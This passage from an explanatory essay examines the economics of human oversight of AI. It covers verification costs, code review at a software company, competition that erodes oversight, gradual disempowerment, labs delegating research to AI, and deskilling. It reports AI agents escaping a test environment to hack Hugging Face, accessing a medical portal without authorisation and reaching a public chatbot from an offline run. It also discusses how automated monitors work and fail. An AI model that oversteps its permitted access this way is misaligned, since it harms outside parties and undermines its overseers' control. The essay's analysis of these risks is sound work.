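In their model, checking takes effort, and more effort catches more errors, though each extra bit of effort catches fewer than the last. If the worker finds an error, she redoes the task herself. Let *h* be the chance that she gets it right, *r* the effort of redoing it, and *k* the difference it makes to her whether the task succeeds or fails. With the letters changed to match the rule above, she gains from checking when

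*p × d × (hk − r) > c*

This is the same rule the company uses, except that it counts what the clerk stands to lose instead of what the company does. A wrong payment may cost the company $500 but lead to just an awkward conversation for her, so she can rationally stop checking long before the company would want her to.

The paper's default values show how far the interests of the worker and the institution can diverge. The worker gets 75 percent of tasks right and the AI system 65 percent. Success rather than failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, which gives her effort only 30 percent of the weight she does. Suppose a task takes her three units of effort. If she hands it to the AI system and doesn't check the result, she saves three units and loses 1.4 from the lower success rate, a net gain of 1.6. The institution gains 0.9 from her saved effort and loses 2.6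 from the lower success rate, a net loss of 1.7. She will check the result only if she is good enough at spotting errors to make the effort worthwhile.

Improving the AI system can lower the success rate. A worker who needs only one unit of effort to do a task herself gets 75 percent right. When the system gets 65 percent right, delegating would mean a loss of 1.4, more than the effort it saves, so she does the task herself. If the system improves to 70 percent, the loss falls to 0.7 and she delegates. If she is too poor at spotting errors to bother checking, the success rate then drops from 75 to 70 percent.

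These results depend on two assumptions. The worker switches suddenly between working by hand and delegating everything because her benefit rises in a straight line with the amount she delegates, so partial delegation is never best. When Huang and colleagues make each further bit of delegation more costly, some workers delegate only part of their work and the switch becomes gradual. Quality still falls after that change, but this result depends on the worker and the institution having different stakes. If their benefits, losses and costs were identical, access to AI could never leave the institution worse off in the basic model.

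That second assumption is realistic for most employees. Based on the model, institutions might narrow the gap by paying workers to check, but only if they can observe the checking, which the Volvo experiment showed can be hard.

Huang and colleagues also fit their model to data from a study of clinicians reading chest X-rays. Working alone, their example clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 44.7 percent of cases. With AI, the clinician matched them in 39.5 percent and took about a third less time per case. Using the model, they estimate that this clinician caught only about 9 percent of the system's errors. But there were just 38 cases, so the difference in accuracy is only two cases, 17 against 15. They present the exercise as a way to connect their model to data, not as a test of it.

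### A company that doubled its output

Software companies keep detailed records of who checked what, so they are a good place to see what happens to supervision when AI speeds up work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told the developers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits, usually for a colleague to review, before it becomes part of the product.

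By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. AI probably didn't cause all of that increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, removing changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate was a 46 percent gain. Even this figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The company is also an unusually favourable case, because it paid for unlimited AI use and had many new projects.

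Reviewers had to deal with the whole increase, whatever its cause. The company's total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

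Because there were so many more pull requests, the number that received a human review more than doubled, but the number that received none grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers evidently had a fairly fixed amount of close attention, and the additional work got a quick approval, an AI review or both.

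The company may have been sensibly following the checking rule. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If the human reviews that disappeared had been catching many serious errors, we would expect to see some sign of it.

The same figures could also hide a growing problem, because a company reverses a change only after somebody notices that it was bad, and fewer people were now looking. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't cover defects, incidents or how easy the code is to maintain. They conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but that they can't rule out some harm.

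It is also unclear whether the company chose this level of oversight. Late in the study, it deliberately began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. But the target set in 2025 was a count of merged pull requests, with no requirement about who should review them. The officer who set it could have seen that count double without learning from it that a third of the changes no longer had a human reviewer.

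Evidence from other software projects is less dramatic. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and this share held steady. For pull requests with traces of AI, the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for much of it.

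Some of the work of supervision falls on people who had no say in whether to use AI. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey in which 77.8 percent of 239 respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. Most also saw low-effort AI submissions from newcomers as a problem. The contributor spends a minute and a few cents on such a submission, while the reviewer may need an hour to find out whether the code works. Because someone else does the checking, the contributor has no reason to submit less.

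### A race between two costs

The software company's experience resembles, on a small scale, what Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect for the whole economy. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, they argue that AI is lowering the cost of doing work much faster than the cost of checking it, so human verification will become the main limit on how much people benefit.

In the basic model, tasks range from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate. The cost of automating task *i* is *i/K*, where *K* stands for computing power and reusable knowledge. The cost of verifying it is *wt/S*, where *w* is the reviewer's wage, *t* is how long it takes to find out whether the result was good, and *S* is the reviewer's experience. An error in computer code may show up in milliseconds, while a bad investment may not show up for years. Someone has to answer for the investment all that time, so it is expensive to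 verify even if reading the proposal takes an hour.

Firms automate a task when automating it costs less than the human wage, and they can afford to verify it when verification costs less than a budget *B*. Tasks that meet both conditions are safe to automate. Catalini and colleagues use the term "Runaway Risk Zone" for tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify.

Suppose AI can cheaply do the easiest 40 percent of tasks and people can afford to verify the easiest 50 percent. People can then verify everything that firms automate. If computing power doubles, AI can do 80 percent, but people can still verify only 50 percent. That puts 30 percent of all tasks in the risk zone, where AI can do the work cheaply but people can't afford to verify it.

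This happens because *K* appears in only one of the two formulas. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about the paper, states this assumption, describing the time a person needs to check work as "fixed by biology". If the same computing power also halved the time mistakes take to come to light, and that time rises in proportion to a task's difficulty, people could afford to verify every task and the risk zone would vanish. Catalini and colleagues accept that better monitoring tools and training could have this effect, but treat them as investments that society must deliberately make. The prediction that the gap will widen therefore depends mainly on the assumption that such tools will improve more slowly than AI.

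Experts may not solve the problem either, because they are expensive. If doubling a reviewer's experience halves the time she needs but nearly triples her wage, each check costs about 40 percent more than before. Catalini and colleagues expect such experts to work mainly in fields like healthcare or finance, where mistakes are costly to the firm. They expect other firms to check only a sample of the work or skip the check. They also fear that automating junior work will leave fewer people with the experience to become experts.

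The model depends on two further choices that make unchecked work look worse and human checking look scarcer. First, it counts only verified AI work as adding to production and treats the rest as waste or hidden risk. That is too strong, because with nobody checking the invoice agent, 99.9 percent of its payments are still correct, and the company does better than it would with a clerk reading each one. Second, the model counts any check that can be reduced to a measurement, such as an automatic test of a program, as ordinary work that a machine can do. This defines human verification as the checking that machines can't yet do, so it is scarce partly by definition.

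The paper's account of why firms check too little is more persuasive because it depends on neither of these choices. Much as in the checking rule, a firm weighs the cost of verification against the share of the damage it will have to pay for. It spends more on verification when it bears more of the damage or runs more agents, and less when the agents are more reliable. If it bears none of the damage, it spends as little as it can. Verification also produces tools and knowledge that help other firms, but the firm isn't paid for that benefit either. Competition adds to the pressure to deploy before checking.

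Christian Catalini told Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, that companies that don't invest in verification are "accumulating hidden risk". He pointed to the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading systems failed in ways that people did not fully understand at the time. The crash is a fair illustration, but we can't tell from one example how large the hidden risk is now.

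### When AI does the checking

But AI can check the work too. If a machine reads invoices for a cent each, far more checks are worth making. Anthropic's automated check stopped far more of the planted commands than its human testers did, so a machine can be cheaper and better than a typical reviewer. The software company kept its rate of reversed changes steady while AI review spread to most of its code.

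Suppose a second AI system screens every payment at $0.01 each, flagging 60 percent of the wrong ones and 1 percent of the good ones. (These figures are invented.) The clerks check only the flagged payments. The table compares the company's options at 100,000 payments a day.

| Policy | Cost of checks | Errors stopped, of 100 | Loss from the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | $0 | 0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
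| Clerks check everything | $50,000 | 80 | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| Clerks check a random 1% | $500 | 0.8 | $49,600 | $50,100 |
| AI screens everything, clerks check what it flags | $1,530 | 48 | $26,000 | $27,530 |

Screening is by far the cheapest policy, and it gives the clerks useful work. About one flagged payment in 18 is wrong, so having a person check a flagged payment is worth more than $22. Checking a payment the screen has passed is worth only $0.16, because the screen has already caught most of the errors. Cheap machine checks therefore make it very worthwhile for people to check the flagged payments, but even less worthwhile for them to check every payment.

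Catalini and colleagues call using AI to check AI an illusion because the system doing the work and the system checking it may share the same blind spots. In their model, AI systems drift away from what people want at a rate proportional to the gap between what agents can do and what people can verify, multiplied by a penalty for these shared blind spots. They assume that the penalty is large but do not measure it. If AI checking narrowed the gap from 30 percent of tasks to 3 percent, the penalty would have to be greater than ten before the checking did more harm than good. The penalty could be that large when a company uses the same model to do the work and to check it, and much smaller when the checker relies on different data.

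Neither of the encouraging results is conclusive. A research vendor wrote the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, so the test couldn't show whether the automated check misses mistakes the agent itself tends to make. At the software company, an error that both the AI author and the AI reviewer missed would not have appeared in the figures until somebody noticed it.

Developers already use AI to make code review easier without handing all of it over. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 percent of developers surveyed used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review, and 25 percent used it to decide which changes deserved their attention. Between 13 and 23 percent let it write review comments on its own. But 89 percent also checked whether AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid, which added work even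 as AI saved them some reading.

The same would happen at the invoice company. Its clerks would still have to check the flagged payments, the very large ones and a random sample of those the screen had passed, since only the sample can show what the screen misses. A forgery could fool the agent, the screen and a clerk who rereads the invoice, so for the sampled payments the clerk may have to phone the supplier. A ten-minute call would cost $5, ten times as much as reading an invoice, and the company could make 100 calls a day for $500.

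The clerks also can't tell from the invoices whether the company should be buying these things. One system can confirm that a payment matches a purchase order, and a second can check the first, even if the agent that placed the order misunderstood what the company needed. Somebody who knows what the money was for has to look at what arrived, and AI reduces the work of that check only to the extent that the company has already told it what to look for.

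## How competition weakens oversight that people still want

A company may stop checking its agent's work, even if the checks are worth what they cost, because it will otherwise lose customers to a competitor that has stopped checking and can now work faster and charge less.

### A game between two firms

Suppose the invoice company has one competitor, which uses a similar agent. Each firm can keep human oversight of its agent or drop it. If both keep it, each earns $3 million a year. If only one drops it, that firm saves on wages, pays suppliers sooner and gets better prices, so it earns $4 million and the other earns $1 million. If both drop it, neither has an advantage and both suffer from their agents' mistakes, so each earns $2 million. The table gives the company's profit first and the competitor's second, in millions of dollars.

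| | Competitor keeps oversight | Competitor drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **Company keeps oversight** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Company drops it** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the competitor keeps oversight, the company earns 4 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping it. If the competitor drops it, the company earns 2 by dropping its own and 1 by keeping it. The company earns more by dropping oversight in both cases, and the competitor faces the same choice. Both companies therefore drop it and earn 2 each, although they would rather both keep it and earn 3 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to keep oversight doesn't help, because each company gains by breaking it.

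Suppose a regulator fines firms that drop oversight, and the expected fine is $2 million, such as a one-in-ten chance of a $20 million fine. If its competitor keeps oversight, a firm now earns $3 million by keeping it and $2 million by dropping it. If its competitor drops oversight, the firm earns $1 million by keeping it and nothing by dropping it. Both firms therefore keep it. Any expected fine above $1 million would have the same effect, because without the fine a firm gains $1 million by dropping oversight, whatever its competitor does. If the threat works, nobody pays the fine and each firm earns $1 million more than it would without the rule. Such firms have a good reason to ask for regulation, as long as it binds their competitors too.

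Without the fine, the handover is only partly willing. Each firm knows what it is giving up and could bring back its clerks, but doing so alone would halve its profit, and the outcome both firms prefer requires both to act.

### When firms have reasons to keep checking

Real markets often have different payoffs. Customers may pay for safety, and if that moves $1.5 million of profit from a firm without oversight to a competitor that has it, each firm earns $2.5 million when only one of them drops oversight. Each firm then earns more by keeping oversight, whatever its competitor does. Catalini expects a market of this kind, and told Murray that companies able to understand and underwrite the risks of AI "will be the ones that profit". But this requires customers to know which firm checks its work, and a supplier can't see whether a clerk has read the invoice.

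The risk of accidents can have the same effect as a fine. If dropping oversight creates a 5 percent chance each year of an accident that costs the firm $30 million, the expected loss is $1.5 million a year, which is enough to make both firms keep oversight. If other people bear half the damage, the firm's expected loss falls to $0.75 million and dropping oversight becomes profitable again. Some companies add checks as they adopt AI. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions a report that Amazon requires senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

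A slower firm may also survive and respond. Suppose each firm keeps oversight until it finds out that the other has dropped it, and then drops its own for good. If a firm's competitor finds out after a year, the firm gains 1 in that year and loses 1 in every later year. Let *δ* be what a dollar of next year's profit is worth to the firm today. Keeping oversight pays if *δ* is at least ½, which is true of most established companies. If discovery takes *L* years, the condition becomes

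*δ^L ≥ ½*

A firm that values next year's dollar at 80 cents will keep overseeing its machines if its competitor would find out within three years that it had stopped, but not if finding out would take four. Oversight also breaks down if a short lead is enough to drive the other firm out of business, because nobody would be left to retaliate. Whether competition ends oversight therefore depends on how visible oversight is and how long a lead lasts.

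### Gradual disempowerment

Researchers on AI risk have applied similar reasoning to whole societies. Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes how society could end up "going out with a whimper" as AI systems get better and better at pursuing measurable goals, such as profit or reported satisfaction, and people gradually lose the ability to steer towards what they really want. Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition between companies and between armed forces would favour AI systems that take over human roles and act in their own interests.

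In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues developed the idea into an argument about economies, states and cultures. They think these systems serve people fairly well both because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because the systems need people. About 60 percent of US GDP goes to workers, and consumers, who earn most of their money by working, account for about 70 percent of spending. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so even a dictator needs the support of some of them. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence protects people more than elections do, and that we overlook it because every society has had it.

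AI could end this dependence. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved to work that machines couldn't do. If AI can do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply, people will have little work left to move to.

Competition pushes firms to hand more control to AI. A firm that insists on strict human oversight may decide more slowly than its rivals and eventually go out of business. Firms can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must also pay payroll taxes on human workers and give them safe working conditions, but they have few such obligations for software. Once firms and workers expect AI to take over a kind of work, they have less reason to invest in training for it, which makes the handover more likely. States face similar pressure from other states.

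Institutions that no longer need people may gradually stop serving them. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI profits to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so has less need to listen to its citizens. An automated force might also fire on a crowd in cases where human soldiers would refuse.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy institution to correct a failing one can just move the problem from one to the other. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people have money, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on their work. Meanwhile, the companies can spend their profits on influencing laws and public opinion.

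In the milder outcome, people are richer than ever but have little say in what the economy produces. In the worst, they can no longer afford land, energy or food. Either could happen even if no AI system seeks power and every system does what its owner asks. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could become permanent and might lead to human extinction.

Each step of the argument is plausible but supported by little measurement. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms with strict oversight to be at a "significant competitive disadvantage", but they don't estimate its size, and the outcome of the two-firm game depends heavily on that size. The last steps of their argument also describe conditions that no society has experienced.

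*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the comparison with oil states to argue for taxing AI use soon, before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. It wrongly claims that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Those countries are closer to the milder outcome, in which the state provides for citizens but gives them little say. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may protect people if they exist before the wealth arrives. That supports acting early, but a tax on AI would also make the government less dependent on its citizens' work, which is what worries Kulveit and colleagues.

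### Objections and replies

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, Tom Davidson accepts that human wages may disappear but points out that people would still own the machines. All income would then go to human owners of capital, unless AI systems earned wages, which governments could tax. Owners could stay competitive without supervising anything by letting AI systems invest their money. Davidson expects this to concentrate wealth and power among a few people, which he considers dangerous, but not to disempower everyone.

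Defenders of the argument reply that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that a formal right can outlast real control. For example, the British tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends it. But the example is weaker evidence that power is lost quietly, since English kings lost theirs partly through a civil war, an execution and a revolution.

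Davidson also doubts that the leaders of the most powerful states and AI companies would compete until they themselves lost control. There are only a few dozen of them, they would deal with each other repeatedly, and truthful AI advisers could warn them and help them reach an agreement. Repeated dealings and early warning are also what sustain restraint in the two-firm game. He guesses that if AI is technically aligned, meaning it does what people intend, the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

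But leaders can fail to agree even when a deal would benefit all of them, because they also have to settle who gets what. Some might accept a lifetime of wealth and power and leave the loss of control to their successors. They may also have less freedom than Davidson assumes. A board can replace a chief executive who slows the company down, and voters or party colleagues can remove a president.

Much of this dispute is about what AI systems would be aligned with. A ministry's AI system could serve the ministry faithfully and make it more powerful at citizens' expense. Davidson is thinking of systems that tell people the truth and act in their interests. He thinks handing decisions to such systems could be very good, given how selfish and incompetent people often are, and that refusing could be a grave mistake. This is the most serious case for giving up control gladly. But people would first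 need a reliable way to tell whether a system serves them, and competition gives them less time to find out.

Davidson expects a slow process to give people time to understand the problem and respond, but Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will have less power to respond by the time they understand it. Davidson tried to build a stronger version of their argument and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his version, hundreds of companies sell AI products that flatter their users and play down long-term risks. People who profit from careless delegation adopt beliefs that justify it, while cautious people use AI less and control a shrinking share of the economy.

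Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, disputes the assumption that society would slide towards disaster without serious opposition. He says that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the risks worse but leave out feedback that would slow them. They describe institutions at length, he adds, but say little about conflict, social movements or how people interpret what is happening to them. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it.

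In the surveys described earlier, most American adults wanted more control over AI, so a backlash has plenty of potential supporters. But Jedlička can't show that it would succeed and doesn't claim to know how strong it would be. Opponents of AI would face the same dilemma as the two firms, since a country that slows down alone may fall behind one that doesn't. His objection makes the future harder to predict, but it doesn't remove the pressure on individual firms or states.

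In a comment on Kulveit's forum post about *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Matthew Barnett asked whether a peaceful loss of human power might be good from an impartial point of view. He compared it to the decline of the aristocracy after the industrial revolution, which few people now regret. The analogy leaves open whether AI systems would have interests that matter morally, as the people who gained power from the aristocracy did. It also doesn't show whether people would give up power willingly, since the aristocrats may have minded losing theirs a great deal.

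### What AI laboratories delegate to AI

AI companies are a good test case because they understand the technology, compete fiercely and often speak about the dangers of losing control. They are also delegating their own research to AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the lines of code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic considers the figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's work. The figure does not measure how much anyone checked the code.

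Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and human review became a bottleneck. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change. In a test on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs that engineers had missed and that later caused incidents on Claude's website.

Anthropic says people are still better at choosing which problems to work on and which results to trust. To measure part of this advantage, it asked its models to suggest a better next step at 129 moments when researchers had gone off course. A Claude judge preferred the best model's suggestion 64 percent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. Models with this record would be useful for advising researchers, but it would be risky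 to replace researchers with them.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leads" means that the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least "collaborates" on more than 90 percent of the work, which means it does large parts of a task under close human direction. None of the measured work was fully autonomous.

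According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how much AI contributed to each task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels. If Claude overestimated its own role, the score would be too high. The rise since February is more informative than the exact figure, provided the ratings were equally reliable in both months.

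Supervision of this work has also become largely automatic. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. A monitoring system checks each action before the agent carries it out, and that month it blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly 50 go to a person. These 50 don't include the checks that researchers make on their own agents, so they aren't a measure of all human supervision. But when the individual researcher doesn't notice a problem, human review depends almost entirely on whether the automated systems pass it on.

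OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a less complete handover. The company says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. However, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People also set the research priorities, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

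These interventions, like the interruptions by Claude Code users, are a poor measure of attention. Their rate should fall as agents improve, whether or not people stay attentive. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

All of these figures come from the companies themselves. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had met its research goal "according to its own metrics". *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. Outside reviewers can help, but they often have to work with the company's evidence. The evaluation organisation METR found in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had judged an earlier model's research ability mainly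 from a survey of 16 employees.

The figures are good evidence that laboratories delegate a lot, but they don't show that competition is the reason. Researchers might use agents just as much if their company had no rivals, because the agents save them time. Anthropic's position on slowing down is more revealing. It expects that it would slow or pause development if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but thinks a pause by one company would mostly change which company is ahead. In terms of the game, it prefers that everyone hold back, but doesn't want to be the only one to do so. However, Anthropic can say this without having to slow down, because no such agreement exists.

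Anthropic also points out that developers can hide training runs much more easily than states can hide missile silos. Secrecy lengthens the time before others notice a broken agreement (*L* in the game). If a developer can gain a lasting lead within that time, the threat of retaliation won't deter it.

Restrictions can also shift work instead of reducing it, even within one company. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened security for its new model Astra because of its possible hacking abilities. The following week, Astra's share of the computing capacity in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2 percent, but about 85 percent of the freed capacity went to other models. This shift may have been harmless or even desirable, since the restrictions were meant for Astra. But it suggests that a general slowdown would require limits on total computing capacity, because researchers will use the capacity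 that a narrower rule frees for other work.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. On 24 February 2026, it replaced this commitment, which had applied regardless of what competitors did, with more flexible rules.

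Anthropic gave competition as a reason for narrowing its AI safety pledge. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes its argument that if one company paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Semafor, an executive also said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor also reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

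This is close to the reasoning in the two-firm game, where a company that pauses alone earns 1 while its rival earns 4, and the unsafe system gets built anyway. The old pledge worked like a self-imposed penalty, since breaking it would have damaged the company's reputation. But the company could change the pledge. Doing so drew some public criticism, but the company evidently expected keeping its promise to do it more harm.

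The stated reason isn't conclusive, because a company that wanted to continue for profit could give the same one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still provides for some oversight through published risk reports and external review, which could reveal problems that a simple threshold would miss. But publishing a risk doesn't oblige the company to stop. The policy also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, so rivalry is now part of the policy. Anthropic revised the document four more times between April and July 2026. Some of these revisions may have been minor, but they show how easily a company can change its own rules.

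Companies can still show restraint under competition, as OpenAI did when it voluntarily paused some of its training in the summer of 2026. A short pause after an accident sets a company back much less than an open-ended promise to wait, and it may also protect the company from further accidents. The change to Anthropic's pledge is better evidence about long-term commitments, which are harder to keep because a company can't know how far ahead its competitors will be when it has to honor them.

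### Speed in war

War can make the dilemma worse because an army that keeps oversight when its rivals drop it may lose a battle, which is more serious than the customers a company might lose. There is also no regulator that can reliably fine a powerful state for dropping oversight. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that rely on people for defence to fall behind those that give more power to AI.

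Armed forces use the term "kill chain" for the steps from finding a target to attacking it. A column in The Straits Times, first published in the Financial Times, says AI can shorten these steps from hours to minutes or seconds. AI can also greatly increase the number of possible targets while leaving the final decision to a person. Suppose a system proposes 120 targets an hour and an officer needs ten minutes to check each one properly, so the army needs 20 officers working at the same time. If it assigns only one, she has 30 seconds per target, which is too little time for real control over most of the attacks she formally approves.

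The pressure to act quickly sometimes comes from the enemy and sometimes from a commander's own choice. A defence system may have to respond to an incoming missile before a person can judge the situation, so people can exercise control mainly in advance, by deciding when to switch the system on and what it may shoot at. With a long list of buildings to attack, a commander can usually assign more officers to check them or attack fewer. If she chooses speed instead, she gives up oversight that she could have kept, although some targets will move before a careful check is finished.

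According to the same column, the distinction between fully autonomous weapons and weapons under human control was one source of the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US government. Such a dispute differs from the two-firm game because the government is both a regulator and a customer, so it may reward companies with contracts for dropping oversight instead of penalising them. A supplier that insists on human control can lose the work to a less demanding rival without changing what the army does. Its refusal has more effect if other suppliers also refuse or if the army can't easily replace its system.

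A rule that requires human control might not change anything for the officer who has 30 seconds per target. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame when a system they barely control fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Commanders under pressure to act quickly have little reason to remove such a person from the loop, because she hardly slows them down and can be blamed for giving approval if the system picks the wrong building.

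## Whether control can be taken back

A company that drops oversight to keep up with a rival may expect to restore it if something goes wrong. For that to work, somebody has to notice the problem and have the authority to act on it. People must still have the skill to do or check the work themselves, and the company must be able to afford to work without the system.

If each of these four conditions held nine times out of ten, independently of the others, the company could take back control only about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). In practice, though, the conditions tend to fail together. A clerk who has forgotten what a forged invoice looks like is less likely to notice one, and a company that can't do without its agent has a motive to ignore her if she does.

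### Noticing a problem and acting on it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were the attackers until 20 July.

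OpenAI had received a warning weeks earlier. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and responders traced it to the agents, but on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The staff seem to have had the authority to act, but they misjudged how serious the activity was. Their decision may have been reasonable at the time, particularly if most alerts of this kind are harmless.

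Another incident went unnoticed for much longer. The Romanian Mediafax report *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* describes an agent that gained unauthorised access to an Australian medical services portal on 18 June while looking for figures on public spending on medicines. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August while reviewing its models' past activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the incident. The authorities said the agent had not reached anyone's personal data.

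In June, OpenAI staff let the evaluation run because they saw no need to stop it. After the July attack, OpenAI made pausing the default when staff are unsure. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the safety, security and research teams now get an alert when the monitoring system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and they should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

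The rule didn't guarantee a quick stop. On 20 September, an agent in a training run that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system caught this after about 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run went on for about two and a half hours. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that an automatic shutdown had failed, so staff had to end the run by hand. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was faster in a similar situation. After detecting unusual activity in its own tests of OpenAI's models on 28 July, it stopped the tests and contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI.

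In most companies, the people who notice a problem have less authority than these teams. The invoice clerk can hold a single payment, but only the finance director can switch off the agent, and she reads a report once a quarter. If other departments have come to rely on the agent, or an outside supplier runs it, she may need their agreement too.

### Skills that fade without practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how automation can erode the skills people need to work without it. Engineers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when the machine fails. Because the machine does the everyday work, the operator gets no practice for taking over, and she spends most of her time watching the machine, which is exhausting. When she does have to take over, something unusual has probably gone wrong, so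 she needs more skill than someone who runs a plant by hand every day. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated systems need more training than their predecessors did.

She also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant once ran it by hand and still draw on that experience, which their successors lack. The first clerk to supervise the invoice company's system spent a decade approving payments, so the company might notice no loss for years and then find that nobody it has hired since can do the job.

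The most direct evidence of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after it.

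Before the introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of those 648 patients, 39 more than they did. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop of six percentage points runs from 1.6 to 10.5, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is very uncertain.

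*Augmentation or erosion* found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling, and treats this one as an early signal. The doctors were not randomly assigned to work with or without AI, so different patients, the season or an existing trend could each explain part of the fall.

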